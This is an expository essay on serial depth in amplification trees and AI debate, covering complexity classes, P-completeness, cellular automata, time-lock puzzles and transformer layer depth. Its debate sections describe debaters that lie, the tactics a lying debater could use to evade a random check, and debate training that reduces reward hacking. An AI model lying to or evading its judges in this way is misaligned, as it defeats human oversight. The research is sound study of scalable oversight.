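| 1,000 | 120,007 | 10¹⁸ | 7 |

Callers can reduce the work that long answers require by asking for a multiple-choice answer instead of a paragraph, but only if the later steps don't need the lost detail. They can also prepare only for the few answers that seem likely and wait when none of them is right. This shortens the chain when one of those answers is right, but the worst-case length stays the same.

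A more basic obstacle is that someone has to find the middle of the tree. This is easy for a formula that is already written down. *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026) restates Spira's theorem with a polynomial-time conversion, and Ganardi and Lohrey show that constant-depth circuits can find the cuts. But a question-decomposition tree often doesn't exist until people ask the questions. In the shuffle, everyone knows in advance that step 16 will be "where is the item now?", but in an investigation the wording of the sixteenth question may depend on the first fifteen answers. In that case nobody can hand it out early, even with a list of possible answers attached.

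Fournier and colleagues also look at how far below log n the depth can go. If each call can combine at most k answers, the depth can't go below log_k n, because drawing on n pieces of information takes at least that many levels. If a call can combine any number of answers, some formulas become much shallower. One example is the comb x₁ + x₂ × (x₃ + x₄ × (x₅ + …)), which is as lopsided as a formula can be. Multiplied out, it is a sum of products, x₁ + x₂x₃ + x₂x₄x₅ + …, and helpers can work out all the products at once. With 101 numbers, there are 51 products with 1,326 factors in total.

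A broad class of formulas can be rebuilt with depth on the order of log d, where d is the largest number of variables multiplied together. For formulas in which nothing cancels out, reducing the depth below that order can provably make the size grow faster than any polynomial.

### Checking a chain that someone else supplies

Suppose somebody gives the caller a list of the item's positions after each of the 32 shuffles. The caller can send out 32 lookups at once, one per shuffle, and accept the list if they all match it. This takes 33 calls and a chain of two, which is fewer calls than the original tree and a far shorter chain. Checking the list takes less work than making it, as is usual, because whoever made it had to follow the item through all 32 shuffles or build the tables.

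A caller without a list of intermediate positions could try every possible list and check them all in parallel. The chain would have only three calls, but there are 64³¹ possible lists, about 10⁵⁶. Savitch's recursion makes fewer calls because it guesses one midpoint at a time.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a training method that relies on supplied intermediate results. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues also claim that an argument that seems irreducibly long can be rearranged into a shallow tree. One debater states the conclusion of the first half, and the debate then continues into only one of the halves.

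Their example is a long step-by-step simulation, such as one of a physical system. Alice states the result after n steps and after n/2 steps. If the final result is wrong, either the midpoint result is wrong or the final result doesn't follow from it, and Bob says which. Alice then gives the midpoint result for the half Bob disputes, and they continue until they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. For the 32 shuffles, this takes five rounds and one lookup.

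Their other example is counting the primes below 2ⁿ. Alice gives the total and the number in the lower half, and subtracting gives the number in the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob picks a half with a wrong count. After n rounds, a single number is left, and the judge only has to add, subtract and test whether that number is prime. For n = 64, this checks a count of the primes among 18 billion billion numbers in 64 rounds. Irving and colleagues say the best known way of computing the count directly takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, or about 4 billion here.

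Each debate follows one path through Savitch's tree. Alice names one midpoint and Bob picks one half to check, whereas the tree's helpers try every midpoint and check both halves. For the 64-point network, a debate takes six rounds and one lookup instead of 4.4 trillion lookups.

But the debaters still have to find the midpoints. Alice has to know where the item is after 16 shuffles, and Bob has to know which half of her account is wrong. Irving and colleagues give both debaters unlimited computing power, and they call their complexity results only analogies.

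"AI Safety via Debate" tested one part of the idea, that a debater must commit to a claim before arguing for it. Two programs saw a handwritten digit that the judge, a small neural network, couldn't see, and took turns revealing one pixel at a time. One program was honest and the other had to lie. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, 74.4% with debate, and 88.9% when the liar also had to name its false digit at the start. According to the paper, this shows why short debates can work, because a claim fixed in advance leaves fewer arguments to cover.

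The halving method fails on random simulations. Suppose the judge wants a typical result of 100 coin flips, and Alice reports 100 heads. Bob can't point to a false step because each flip is possible, yet the full record has a probability of about one in 10³⁰. Irving and colleagues considered fixing the random numbers in advance as part of the question, but they thought real systems probably couldn't learn to debate that way, especially about chaotic environments, and they left the problem open.

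*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later gave a protocol for random steps. As *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes it, a debater states the probability of the next bit of the record, and the opponent can stop the debate to challenge it. The judge then settles the disputed probability using human judgements, which may vary. Bob can point to a false probability as an error, which he could not do with an unlikely run of luck.

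### Choosing a holiday, and PSPACE

Irving and colleagues compare debate with amplification using the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. If the judge can compare any two destinations, Alice can win only by naming the best one, because Bob would otherwise name a better one. Two statements are enough, however many destinations there are. The debate gets longer if Bali has a hidden flaw. Alice might point out that a new passport won't arrive in time, and Bob might reply that an expedited one takes only two weeks.

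Irving and colleagues say that amplification, which has to find the best of n destinations by asking subquestions, necessarily needs a depth of log n. For 1,000 destinations, a knockout tournament takes 999 comparisons in ten rounds. The log n depth is necessary only if each call can read just a few answers. A caller who could read 499,500 replies could ask about every pair at once and pick the destination that never loses. Real callers can't read that many, so debate has a real advantage, but it comes from not counting the work Bob does to find the better destination. Irving and colleagues add that the advantage disappears if the part of the amplified system that chooses subquestions is itself trained as an opponent. Debate also needs log n rounds for some questions, such as checking the average of a large data set, where the debaters have to keep halving the data.

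Debate and amplification become equivalent in theory with longer debates and deeper trees. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer using memory that grows polynomially with the length of the question (as its square or cube, say), no matter how long the computation takes. Irving and colleagues show that optimal debate with polynomially many statements answers every question in PSPACE, if the judge can do any polynomial-time calculation. They match debate to a description of PSPACE in terms of games of polynomial length, and amplification to one in terms of recursion of polynomial depth.

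The depth in the second description is nesting depth, and the shuffle shows that a tree with n levels can have a chain of about 2ⁿ calls. Irving and colleagues remark that their comparison is the same whether or not a later subquestion can use an earlier answer, and Savitch's recursion explains why. One person can work through the whole tree while keeping notes only on the current question at each level. If the notes take m bits, they have at most 2ᵐ possible states, so the work takes at most about 2ᵐ steps. Halving 2ᵐ steps repeatedly until one remains takes m levels. If each call can ask only two questions, each halving needs about m further levels to reach every possible midpoint, so the chain has about m² calls.

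Every tree of polynomial nesting depth can be rebuilt with a chain of polynomial length, but the rebuilt tree is too large to use in practice. For notes of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of plain text, there are roughly 10³⁰¹ midpoints to ask about at every level.

Trees that are exponentially deep can answer harder questions. *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains how they can answer questions in EXP, the class of questions that a computer can answer in exponential time, even if it uses an exponential amount of memory. The person asks for the machine's state and the symbol it is reading at step i, or for the symbol j places away at that step, and never looks at the whole memory. Each answer follows from a few answers about step i − 1. The questions stay short because even an enormous step number has relatively few digits. But the tree is as deep as the computation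 is long, and nobody knows how to rebuild all such trees with a polynomial chain.

### How long a debate has to be

In the simulation debate, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, but someone still has to carry out every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) quantify this. For a computation of T steps that uses m bits of memory, the debaters need time proportional to T log T, so debating honestly takes only slightly more work than doing the computation. The judge needs time proportional to m log T and a fixed number of human judgements. The judge's time is consistent with a debate that halves the computation log₂ T times and shows the judge a full state each time. The original debate proposal could require an honest debater to simulate exponentially many steps.

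A judge can read even less if the debate itself gets longer. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits of a debate that the judge has to read. They start with a circuit, where each yes-or-no operation is a gate. In one protocol, the debaters, Alice and Bob, walk down from the final gate to a single input, and the judge reads one bit per level plus the input. In the other, Alice writes out the result of every gate, Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs, and the judge checks only that gate. The judge then reads log₂(size) + 3 bits, which give the gate's location, its result and its two inputs.

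For a circuit with n² gates and n levels, the judge reads about n bits in the first protocol but only about 2 log₂ n in the second. For a tree of 63 yes-or-no calls, nine bits are enough, whether the calls form a chain or run in parallel. The depth of the computation therefore no longer affects how much the judge reads, although Alice's record is now as long as the computation. If an answer depends on every bit of an m-bit input, the judge provably must read at least log₂ m bits, or about 20 for a million-bit input. These results again assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and what happens with weaker ones remains open.

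Experiments with trained models have so far used much shorter debates. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used an AI judge to give rewards and compared training with only a statement from Alice, with Bob's reply added, and with a rebuttal from Alice added after that. The rebuttal helped more when the judge was too weak to solve the problems itself. With the rebuttal, the weak judge nearly matched the accuracy the standard judge reached after Bob's reply. This suggests that extra turns can partly make up for a weaker judge, but a test of one extra turn is little evidence about debates with dozens.

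Bob's search for the error remains the hard part. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, ask what happens if Bob can't tell which of Alice's claims is false and has to pick one at random. They use the example of a claim that holds if most of 99 published papers support it. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of them do, and in fact most don't. Then at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support must be wrong, and Bob has a one-in-four chance of picking one. They call the inverse of this chance, here 4, the sensitivity ρ. (The full definition covers any rule for combining answers.)

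If each of those papers rests on 99 further claims, and so on for d levels, Bob follows one random path down and reaches an error with a probability of at least 1 in ρᵈ. For three levels, that is 1 in 64, so a few hundred debates will almost certainly expose a false claim, whereas checking the whole tree would take 970,299 judgements at the bottom level. Alice could evade Bob's random check by saying that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support her, since a single error would then change the result and Bob would have to check all 50. The rules therefore make her lose if her claim is too sensitive to errors.

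This method does worst on a chain of steps that must all be correct. If Alice lists 32 shuffles and one is wrong, a Bob who picks at random finds it one time in 32. Halving the list doesn't improve his odds, because he has an even chance of choosing the wrong half in each of five rounds. Li and colleagues prove that no other method does substantially better if it can only put questions to human judgement and can't look inside it. Bob and the judge together need on the order of ρᵈ questions. For the shuffles, that is about 32 lookups, which Bob can do all at once. In harder cases he may have no such lookup, and Li and colleagues warn that finding the flawed step could take far more computation than Alice used to write it.

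## Chains that are believed not to shorten

Table doubling cuts the shuffle's chain from 63 calls to six because the item can be in only 64 places. If each step passes on hundreds of bits, no caller can prepare for every possible state, so shortening the chain takes a different method. Many problems have such a method, but for others nobody has found one, and most complexity theorists believe none exists.

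### What makes a chain unavoidable

A chain is unavoidable if no tree of feasible size gives the same answer with a much smaller serial depth. Size here must mean the number of distinct questions. A yes-or-no function whose smallest unfolded tree has size τ needs a depth of at most about 3.4 log₂ τ, so a function that needs 1,000 logical operations in a row has an unfolded tree of at least 10⁸⁸ steps. Long unavoidable chains of logical operations therefore occur only where later steps keep reusing earlier results.

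No single question strictly requires a chain, because somebody could have memorised the answer, so complexity theorists study how the chain grows as the question gets longer. A problem is in the class NC ("Nick's class") if circuits can solve it for n-bit inputs with size growing no faster than a power of n and depth no faster than a power of log n. Each question here is small enough for one logical operation to answer, the circuit's size is the number of distinct questions, and its depth is the serial depth. The shuffle and Savitch's street network are both in NC.

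The full definition also requires that a machine with very little memory, on the order of log n bits, be able to write the circuit down. Otherwise, finding the circuit could take a long calculation that the circuit's depth doesn't include.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) calls the same class TC. Gates in TC circuits can take a majority vote among any number of inputs, which reduces depth by at most a factor of about log n.

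P is the class of problems a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a power of n. Everything in NC is in P, because one worker can carry out all the gates in turn. Nearly everyone in the field believes that P also contains problems outside NC, but nobody has proved it. The best available evidence is P-completeness. A problem in P is P-complete if a machine with very little memory can translate every other problem in P into it. Such a translation can run in parallel, so a parallel method for one P-complete problem would give a parallel method for all of P.

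Failing to find a parallel method for a problem is much weaker evidence that its chain can't be shortened than a proof that the problem is P-complete. Bipartite matching is the problem of pairing everyone in one group with someone in another, given a list of who is willing to pair with whom. Since the 1980s, theorists had known a fast parallel method that uses random bits, but none that works without them, and nobody had shown the problem to be P-complete. Aaronson (2026), in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, describes a proof by five other computer scientists that the random bits are unnecessary.

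Beliefs about hardness sometimes prove false. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a 1999 assumption about 3-SAT, the problem of whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. Theorists had derived many other hardness results from the hypothesis, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, which says that some polynomials with short definitions have no small circuit of additions and multiplications. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports lowering his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the first result and raising it to 96% after the second.

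Neither result settles whether NC equals P, and even a proof that P ≠ NP would leave the question open. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes that the new proof provides no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes.

### Evaluating a circuit

The standard P-complete problem is circuit evaluation. You get a network of AND, OR and NOT gates with values for its inputs, and you have to say what comes out at the end. Suppose the inputs are a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, and there are five gates:

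1. g₁ = a AND b, which is 0.
2. g₂ = g₁ OR c, which is 1.
3. g₃ = g₁ OR g₂, which is 1.
4. g₄ = g₂ AND g₃, which is 1.
5. g₅ = NOT g₄, which is 0.

One worker can evaluate the gates in order, in time proportional to the number of gates. Adding a second worker doesn't speed this up, because each gate uses the result of the one before.

If every gate fed only one later gate, the network would be a formula, and repeatedly cutting it in the middle would reduce the depth to order log n. Here g₁ and g₂ each feed two gates. A cut through a large circuit may have to cross 100 wires instead of one, and the caller can't prepare for every combination of their values.

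Every problem in P translates into this one because a circuit can simulate a computer. The computer's memory can be written as a row of bits, with a new row for each time step. For a simple enough machine, each bit depends on only a few bits in the row above, so a few gates can compute it. A computation of T steps on m bits becomes T layers of about m small clusters of gates. A method that could always evaluate such a circuit in far fewer than T rounds could therefore shorten every computation that a computer can feasibly do.

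### Rule 110

A cellular automaton is a row of cells that all change at once according to a fixed local rule. In Rule 110, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends on its left neighbour, itself and its right neighbour:

| Left, self, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Starting from a single 1 with zeros everywhere else, the first seven steps are:

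```
00000001
00000011
00000111
00001101
00011111
00110001
01110011
11010111
```

To find the value of one cell in a one-dimensional cellular automaton after N steps, a caller asks for the values of three cells one step earlier, then for the cells those depend on, and so on back to the start. If each answer is reused, there are (N + 1)² distinct questions, and the longest chain has N + 1 calls. For 1,000 steps, that is 1,002,001 questions and a chain of 1,001 calls.

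Extra workers therefore help a great deal, since about 1,000 of them can stay busy on average, but they can't shorten the chain to something like the logarithm of 1,000. Liu and colleagues call problems outside TC "inherently serial", though some of these problems contain plenty of parallel work.

A lookup table can shorten the chain somewhat. The table lists, for each of the 2,097,152 blocks of 21 cells, what the middle cell will be ten steps later. Building it takes about 2.8 million entries in total and a chain of ten. The caller can then jump ten rows at a time, which shortens the chain from 1,001 to about 110. Jumping 100 rows at a time would require a table with 2²⁰¹ entries, about 3 × 10⁶⁰.

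Other rules make it possible to skip many steps. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. The same pattern holds at some larger distances. After 1,024 steps, a cell is 1 if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places away started as 1, so two lookups replace the whole simulation.

Liu and colleagues argue that Rule 110 has no such shortcut because it can run any computer program, but the argument also requires it to run those programs efficiently. Matthew Cook's original construction, published in 2004, was exponentially slow. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found a faster one in 2006, which proved that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete.

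Assuming NC ≠ P, P-completeness rules out chains that grow like a power of log n but not chains that grow like √n, so some steps may still be unnecessary. At practical sizes, a problem inside NC might even need a longer chain than one outside it. For an input of a million bits, (log₂ n)³ is about 7,900 and √n is 1,000.

### Chains that are long by design

Cryptographers sometimes want a chain that nobody can shorten. The simplest way to make one is to apply a hash function repeatedly, using each output as the next input. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns any input into 256 bits that look random.

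If the hash were a truly random function that people could use only by querying its value at chosen inputs, computing the chain step by step would provably be unavoidable. Until someone knows the result of step 999, the input to step 1,000 could be any of about 10⁷⁷ strings, and a billion billion guesses would include the right one with a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁹. For a real hash function, this is an assumption. The SHA-256 algorithm is public, and nobody has proved that it has no structure that would let someone skip steps.

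The assumption is also much stronger than NC ≠ P, because it requires that practically every starting point give a chain that can't be shortened even a little. Checking a chain is still easy to do in parallel. If someone supplies a million evenly spaced values from a chain of a trillion hashes, a million workers can each redo a million hashes and confirm the whole chain.

Time-lock puzzles, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed in 1996, have a secret shortcut. The setter multiplies two large primes to get N. The solver starts with a number x, squares it and keeps the remainder after dividing by N, then repeats this on each new remainder for t squarings in all. The last remainder unlocks a message.

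With N = 77, x = 2 and t = 10, the remainders are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The setter knows that 77 = 7 × 11, and that powers of 2 modulo 77 therefore repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 steps. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 after dividing by 60. So the answer is 2⁴ = 16, after two squarings instead of ten. (With such a small N, the solver also sees the remainders repeat. With a well-chosen large N, that practically never happens.)

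In 1999, Rivest published a puzzle of this kind with about 80 trillion squarings, which he expected to take 35 years. A setter who knows the primes needs only a few thousand multiplications. Bernard Fabrot, a programmer, solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing. He still did every squaring in turn, but finished early because each one took far less time on a modern processor than Rivest had allowed for.

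The puzzle relies on two unproven assumptions, that nobody can factor N quickly and that nobody can skip squarings without the factors. The chain's length depends on what the solver knows, since anyone who has the factors can skip nearly all of it.

The same chain is provably unavoidable for a method that only adds and multiplies. Starting from x and squaring t times gives x raised to the power 2ᵗ, and multiplying two earlier results can at most double the highest power. Such a method therefore needs t multiplications in a row to get the full polynomial. The setter avoids this by working with remainders.

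Chains of additions and multiplications that don't build up high powers can always be shortened. According to *Computational Complexity*, a circuit whose size and highest power both grow no faster than a power of n can be rebuilt with depth on the order of (log n)².

### Planning under uncertainty

A Markov decision process is a standard model of planning when outcomes are uncertain. In each state, the planner chooses an action, which brings a reward and leads to a new state with known probabilities. The usual way to find the best plan is to work backwards from the last step. The value of a state with one step left is the best immediate reward, the value with two steps left depends on those values, and so on, so a plan with 1,000 steps gives a chain of 1,000 rounds.

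In 1987, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that finding the best plan is P-complete when actions have uncertain outcomes and in NC when the outcomes are certain. Savitch's recursion also works when outcomes are certain, with the best total reward in place of the shortest distance. With 64 states and 1,024 steps, it takes ten rounds and compares 262,144 midpoints in each, if callers share answers. The method fails when outcomes are uncertain, because an action may lead to any of several midpoints, and whether it is a good choice depends on how much each midpoint is worth.

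The hardness comes from evaluating circuits of AND and OR gates. Each gate becomes a state. At an OR gate, the planner chooses which input to move to, and at an AND gate, chance picks one. The planner wins by reaching a circuit input with the value 1. The planner can win with certainty exactly when the circuit outputs 1, so computing the best chance of winning is enough to evaluate the circuit.

This argument assumes the planner needs an exact answer. If the output is 0 and the path passes 20 AND gates, the planner might still win with a probability of 1 − 2⁻²⁰, or 99.9999%. A planner satisfied with a rough estimate doesn't need to distinguish this from a certain win. Discounting also limits the length of chain needed for a rough estimate. If a reward loses 1% of its value with each step of delay, and rewards at each step are of similar size, everything after step 459 makes up less than 1%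 of the total. A chain of 459 rounds is enough for a good estimate, however long the plan.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite the 1987 result as a reason to expect that a neural network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single forward pass. This follows for exact plans over long horizons if NC ≠ P and the network's size grows at most polynomially with the problem's size. The theorem doesn't imply it for approximate plans with discounting.

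### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues apply this theory to machine learning. They define a problem as parallel if it is in TC and as inherently serial otherwise, and they assume that some problems in P are inherently serial. They hypothesize that more parallel computation alone won't be enough for many important tasks, including reasoning, decision making and modelling things that change over time. They think cellular automata, many-body mechanics, sequential decisions and mathematical question answering are inherently serial, but the support for these four claims is very uneven.

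Prediction has been proved P-complete for Rule 110 and many other cellular automata. For many-body mechanics, the argument relies on constructions in which moving objects act as a computer. In 1982, Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli showed that billiard balls bouncing off walls and one another can carry out any computation. A general method for predicting such a system to a fixed precision would therefore have to be able to simulate any program.

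Most arrangements of balls aren't computers, though. On the web page that accompanies the paper, Liu and colleagues point out that the position of one ball bouncing in a box has a simple formula, whereas the positions of five colliding balls do not. They also suggest replacing the serial question with a coarser one that isn't serial. For example, the temperature and pressure of a room can be predicted without following individual particles.

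For sequential decisions, Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about an environment they designed for the purpose:

1. The agent sees a circuit of AND and OR gates with its input values filled in. Next to it is a plain chain of k gates, all of which output 1.
2. The agent picks a gate from one of them, and the other disappears.
3. The agent may then pick one more gate at each step.
4. If all the chosen gates output 1, the reward is the depth of the deepest one. Otherwise the reward is zero.

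To make a good first choice, the agent must judge whether the circuit's deepest gate that outputs 1 is deeper than k. Lefteris Kirousis and Paul Spirakis showed in 1988 that even estimating this depth to within a constant factor is P-complete. If a parallel method always chose well, then for a circuit with 1,000 gates, one could run it on 11 copies of the environment at once, with chains of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 gates. The chain length at which the agent's preference switches gives the depth to within a constant factor, so the agent would have solved a P-complete problem in parallel.

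Unless TC = P, every parallel decision rule earns less than any given fraction of the best possible reward, however small, in some environment. Accepting rough answers doesn't help here, unlike in the planning example. But the environment is a circuit puzzle by construction, and Liu and colleagues only conjecture that similar cases are common in practice. They also list ways around the theorem. A slow, serial training process might find a good rule that then runs quickly, the agent might simulate its environment step by step before acting, or its users might put up with rare disasters.

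The case for an unavoidable chain is weakest for mathematical question answering. Liu and colleagues start from GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems, where the solution to each problem is a network of quantities computed from earlier ones. They compare evaluating this network to evaluating an arithmetic circuit, which is P-complete in general. However, these word problems rarely multiply long sequences of computed quantities together, so the polynomial being computed has low degree. The network can then be rebuilt with a depth on the order of (log n)², and the comparison gives no reason to expect an unavoidable chain. The argument would need problems that build up high powers, or that involve many comparisons and case distinctions.

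Liu and colleagues also cite tests by Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck (2025) on four sets of competition-style mathematics problems. With the same number of tokens, one long chain of reasoning did better than a majority vote among several short ones. This is evidence against voting, where every copy attempts the whole question, but it gives little evidence about copies that split the question between them.

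### Typical cases and problems beyond P

All the P-completeness results concern the worst case. Liu and colleagues concede that a parallel method may handle most of the instances that come up in practice. The shuffle is an example, since most of its lookups are unnecessary when the items form a short loop. The theory does not establish how often real tasks resemble the hard cases. Hash chains are the main exception. Their typical instances are plausibly serial, but only because people designed them with the aim of making every instance hard.

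For problems outside P, total work usually becomes the obstacle before serial depth does. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking one group means looking up 44,850 pairs, all of which can be done at once. Checking every possible group at once would also keep the chain short, but there are more than 10²⁶³ groups of 300 among just 1,000 users.

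Liu and colleagues exclude such problems from their hypothesis for this reason, yet their paper opens with the example of Sudoku. They contrast easy puzzles, where people can fill in many blanks independently, with hard ones, where they say no algorithm can shortcut the long chain of dependent steps. But Sudoku generalized to grids of any size is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Solvers can also try different guesses for a blank in parallel. A person who fills in a hard grid one deduction at a time reduces total work by using a long chain to avoid an enormous number of guesses.

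## What a wide network can do in one pass

A chain of steps that nobody can shorten makes a team of people wait, but it could be a worse problem for iterated amplification. The trained model X has to immediately give the answers that a person reached with many helpers, and a network that answers immediately has a fixed number of layers. If an answer takes more steps in a row than those layers can perform, longer training won't help.

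### Why serial depth might limit a fast model

Write S, as before, for the serial depth of the tree behind an answer, and c for the number of dependent steps that the fast model can perform before it answers. The argument has four premises:

1. The amplified answer rests on a chain of S dependent calls.
2. No shorter route of feasible width gives the same answer.
3. The fast model's capacity c is fixed.
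4. S is larger than c.

If all of them hold, X can't learn to give the answer. How soon this happens depends on the tree. Suppose c is 20 calls. In the sum over stars, where the chain grows by only one call per star, X could learn sums of up to 19 stars. In the shuffle, X could learn 8 repetitions, which take 15 calls in a row, but not 16, which take 31. Past these limits, a person working with X would still do better than X alone, but X couldn't learn to match that.

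One objection is that the chain belongs to the tree, which X never works through. Christiano and colleagues suggest that X may learn heuristics that treat a problem as a whole, which can be much more efficient than solving the pieces separately. The serial depth of any tree is therefore only an upper limit on the depth the question requires, and the argument has to use the shallowest tree of feasible size.

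Table doubling gives a much shallower tree for the shuffle. A long chain of hashes probably has no such tree, and P-complete problems have none in the worst case if NC ≠ P. For most questions that people ask, nobody has proved whether a much shallower tree exists.

An approximate answer may also be enough for X, as it can be for a planner when distant rewards matter little. But approximation helps less when every step in a chain has to be right. If each of the shuffle's 63 calls is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain is right only 53% of the time.

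The capacity c is fixed only for a model that answers in one forward pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite theoretical results showing that, if such a model has a fixed number of layers, circuits can match it with a depth that is constant or grows like log n for an input of n tokens, depending on the assumptions. This limit on depth doesn't apply to a model that writes out a chain of thought, because each written token feeds into another pass. Such a model needs at least S/c tokens, and the user pays for them with every answer.

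Writing out the reasoning also affects how much computation training takes. Christiano's claim that an inefficient tree adds no computation per round assumes that a call to X takes about the same amount in every round. If X has to work through the chain in writing, its calls get longer as the chain grows. After 20 doublings, the shuffle and the sum both have 2,097,151 calls, but their different serial depths require answers of different lengths. With c at 20, X would need at least 105,000 tokens per answer for the shuffle but only two for the sum, provided the network is wide enough to take in the million values that the sum adds up.

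S and c are hard to compare because their units differ. S counts calls, each of which may stand for 15 minutes of a person's thinking, while a network performs additions and multiplications.

### Which steps fit side by side

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, for each token of its input, and each layer updates all the vectors at the same time. A layer has two main parts. Attention updates each vector with a sum of information from the vectors of earlier tokens, weighted by relevance. A small network then processes each vector separately.

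Some steps of a question-decomposition tree suit this design much better than others:

| Kind of step | Example | Can a wide, shallow network do many at once? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent lookups | Whether each of 32 contracts contains a clause | Yes, in about one layer |
| Sums and maxima | The total or the highest of n bids | Yes, with about log₂ n steps of pairwise combining |
| Composition over a small state | Where an item is after T shuffles | Yes, with about log₂ T rounds of table doubling |
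| Checking stated intermediates | Whether 32 claimed positions are right | Yes, once somebody supplies them |
| Iteration over a large state | 1,000 hashes in a row | No known way |
| Questions chosen in the light of earlier answers | The next step of an investigation | Only for the questions it can prepare in advance |

Table doubling stores an entry for every possible state. If each token's vector holds the entry for one state, an input of a million tokens can hold the table for a state of about 20 bits. A state of 30 bits would need a thousand times as many tokens.

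The row on checking implies that a network could in principle confirm a long written derivation in one pass, even if it could not produce the conclusion in one pass. It would check all the lines in parallel, each against the one before.

Most of the cost comparison in the transit example consists of independent lookups and sums, which a wide network can do in parallel. The exception is computing how this project differs from a comparable one, because that depends on which comparison is used. If there are only five plausible comparisons, the network can compute the difference for each and discard four of the results. If the list is open-ended, it has to identify the comparison first.

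### The network that followed 63 shuffles

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues trained a small network to answer questions that require a long chain of steps over a small state. The network read a shuffle as up to 64 facts of the form "item x goes to place y". Six layers processed the facts, and could combine information from all of them. Three more layers then used the processed facts to answer a question, such as where x ends up after the shuffle is repeated 45 times. One question in five involved between 32 and 63 repetitions.

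The first six layers had no access to the question. Christiano and colleagues designed the network this way so that it could process each shuffle once and reuse the result for many questions, which made training about ten times faster. Anything these layers computed therefore had to be useful whichever item the question named. The three question layers can follow an item through only about three lookups in a row, one per layer, so most of the work for 63 repetitions must have happened in the first six layers.

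Table doubling would explain this. In the first layer, the network combines the fact about x with the fact about the place where x goes, which gives x's position after two shuffles. In the second layer, it combines this result with what the first layer computed for that position, which gives x's position after three and four shuffles. The distance can double with every layer, so six layers are enough for 64 shuffles.

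The facts only need to store where each item is after 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 12, 16, 32 and 48 shuffles, rather than all 64 positions. Any number up to 63 is a sum of at most three of these, such as 45 = 32 + 12 + 1, so the three question layers can make one lookup for each term. The nine positions take 54 bits, and each vector had 512 numbers to store them in.

Christiano and colleagues didn't look inside the network, so nobody knows whether it worked this way. It may instead have worked out which loop each item is in and counted along the loop, which is another kind of table. Their plots show accuracy rising later in training for questions with more repetitions. This fits a network that built longer steps out of shorter ones, but it also fits other methods, because X got correct training answers for questions with few repetitions before it got them for the rest.

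Briefly training a large language model on a similar task gave a much weaker result. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, was trained on 900 examples to follow an item through 2 to 10 repetitions of a shuffle of 30 items and reply immediately with a number. It learned to follow an item for up to six repetitions, though its accuracy fell as repetitions were added, and it did no better than chance from seven on. When it had to follow items through two separate shuffles and add the results, it learned one repetition of each but never two of each, even with only six items per shuffle. Across all the tasks in this set of tests, GPT-3.5 performed about as many total steps on two independent chains as on one, or fewer.

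By contrast, GPT-3.5 learned to add at least 50 numbers without reaching an obvious limit. That matches the table, in which sums are easy. The failure on two shuffles doesn't match it, because a wide network has room to follow both. One likely reason for the failure is that the model wasn't trained enough to learn to use that room. The supervised version of the 2018 network needed tens of millions of examples to learn its tasks, and OpenAI's fine-tuning service may change only a small part of the model.

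### Thousands of gates and a few dozen layers

Opaque serial depth, which for a standard language model is the depth of one forward pass, is one way to put a number on c. The upper limits that Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate for the four Gemma 3 models, at the longest input that each can take, are:

| Model | Layers | Depth of one pass | Steps per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 173 |
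| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 183 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 182 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 188 |

A pass through Gemma 3 1B is 4,490 steps deep but allows far fewer steps of reasoning. A typical layer takes 169 steps, of which attention accounts for 71 and the small network after it for 28. Another 68 rescale the numbers to keep them from becoming too large or too small, and two add each part's result to the vector. Looking up one fact earlier in the prompt and copying it takes all 71 steps of attention, so the model can make at most 26 such lookups in a row, one per layer.

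Most of the steps come from adding long lists of numbers in pairs. If the vectors of Gemma 3 1B were four times as wide, each of these sums would need two more rounds of addition. With the size of the attention heads unchanged, that would add 16 steps to every layer, or 416 to the whole pass. This is about two and a half layers' worth of steps, but the model could make no more sequential lookups than before.

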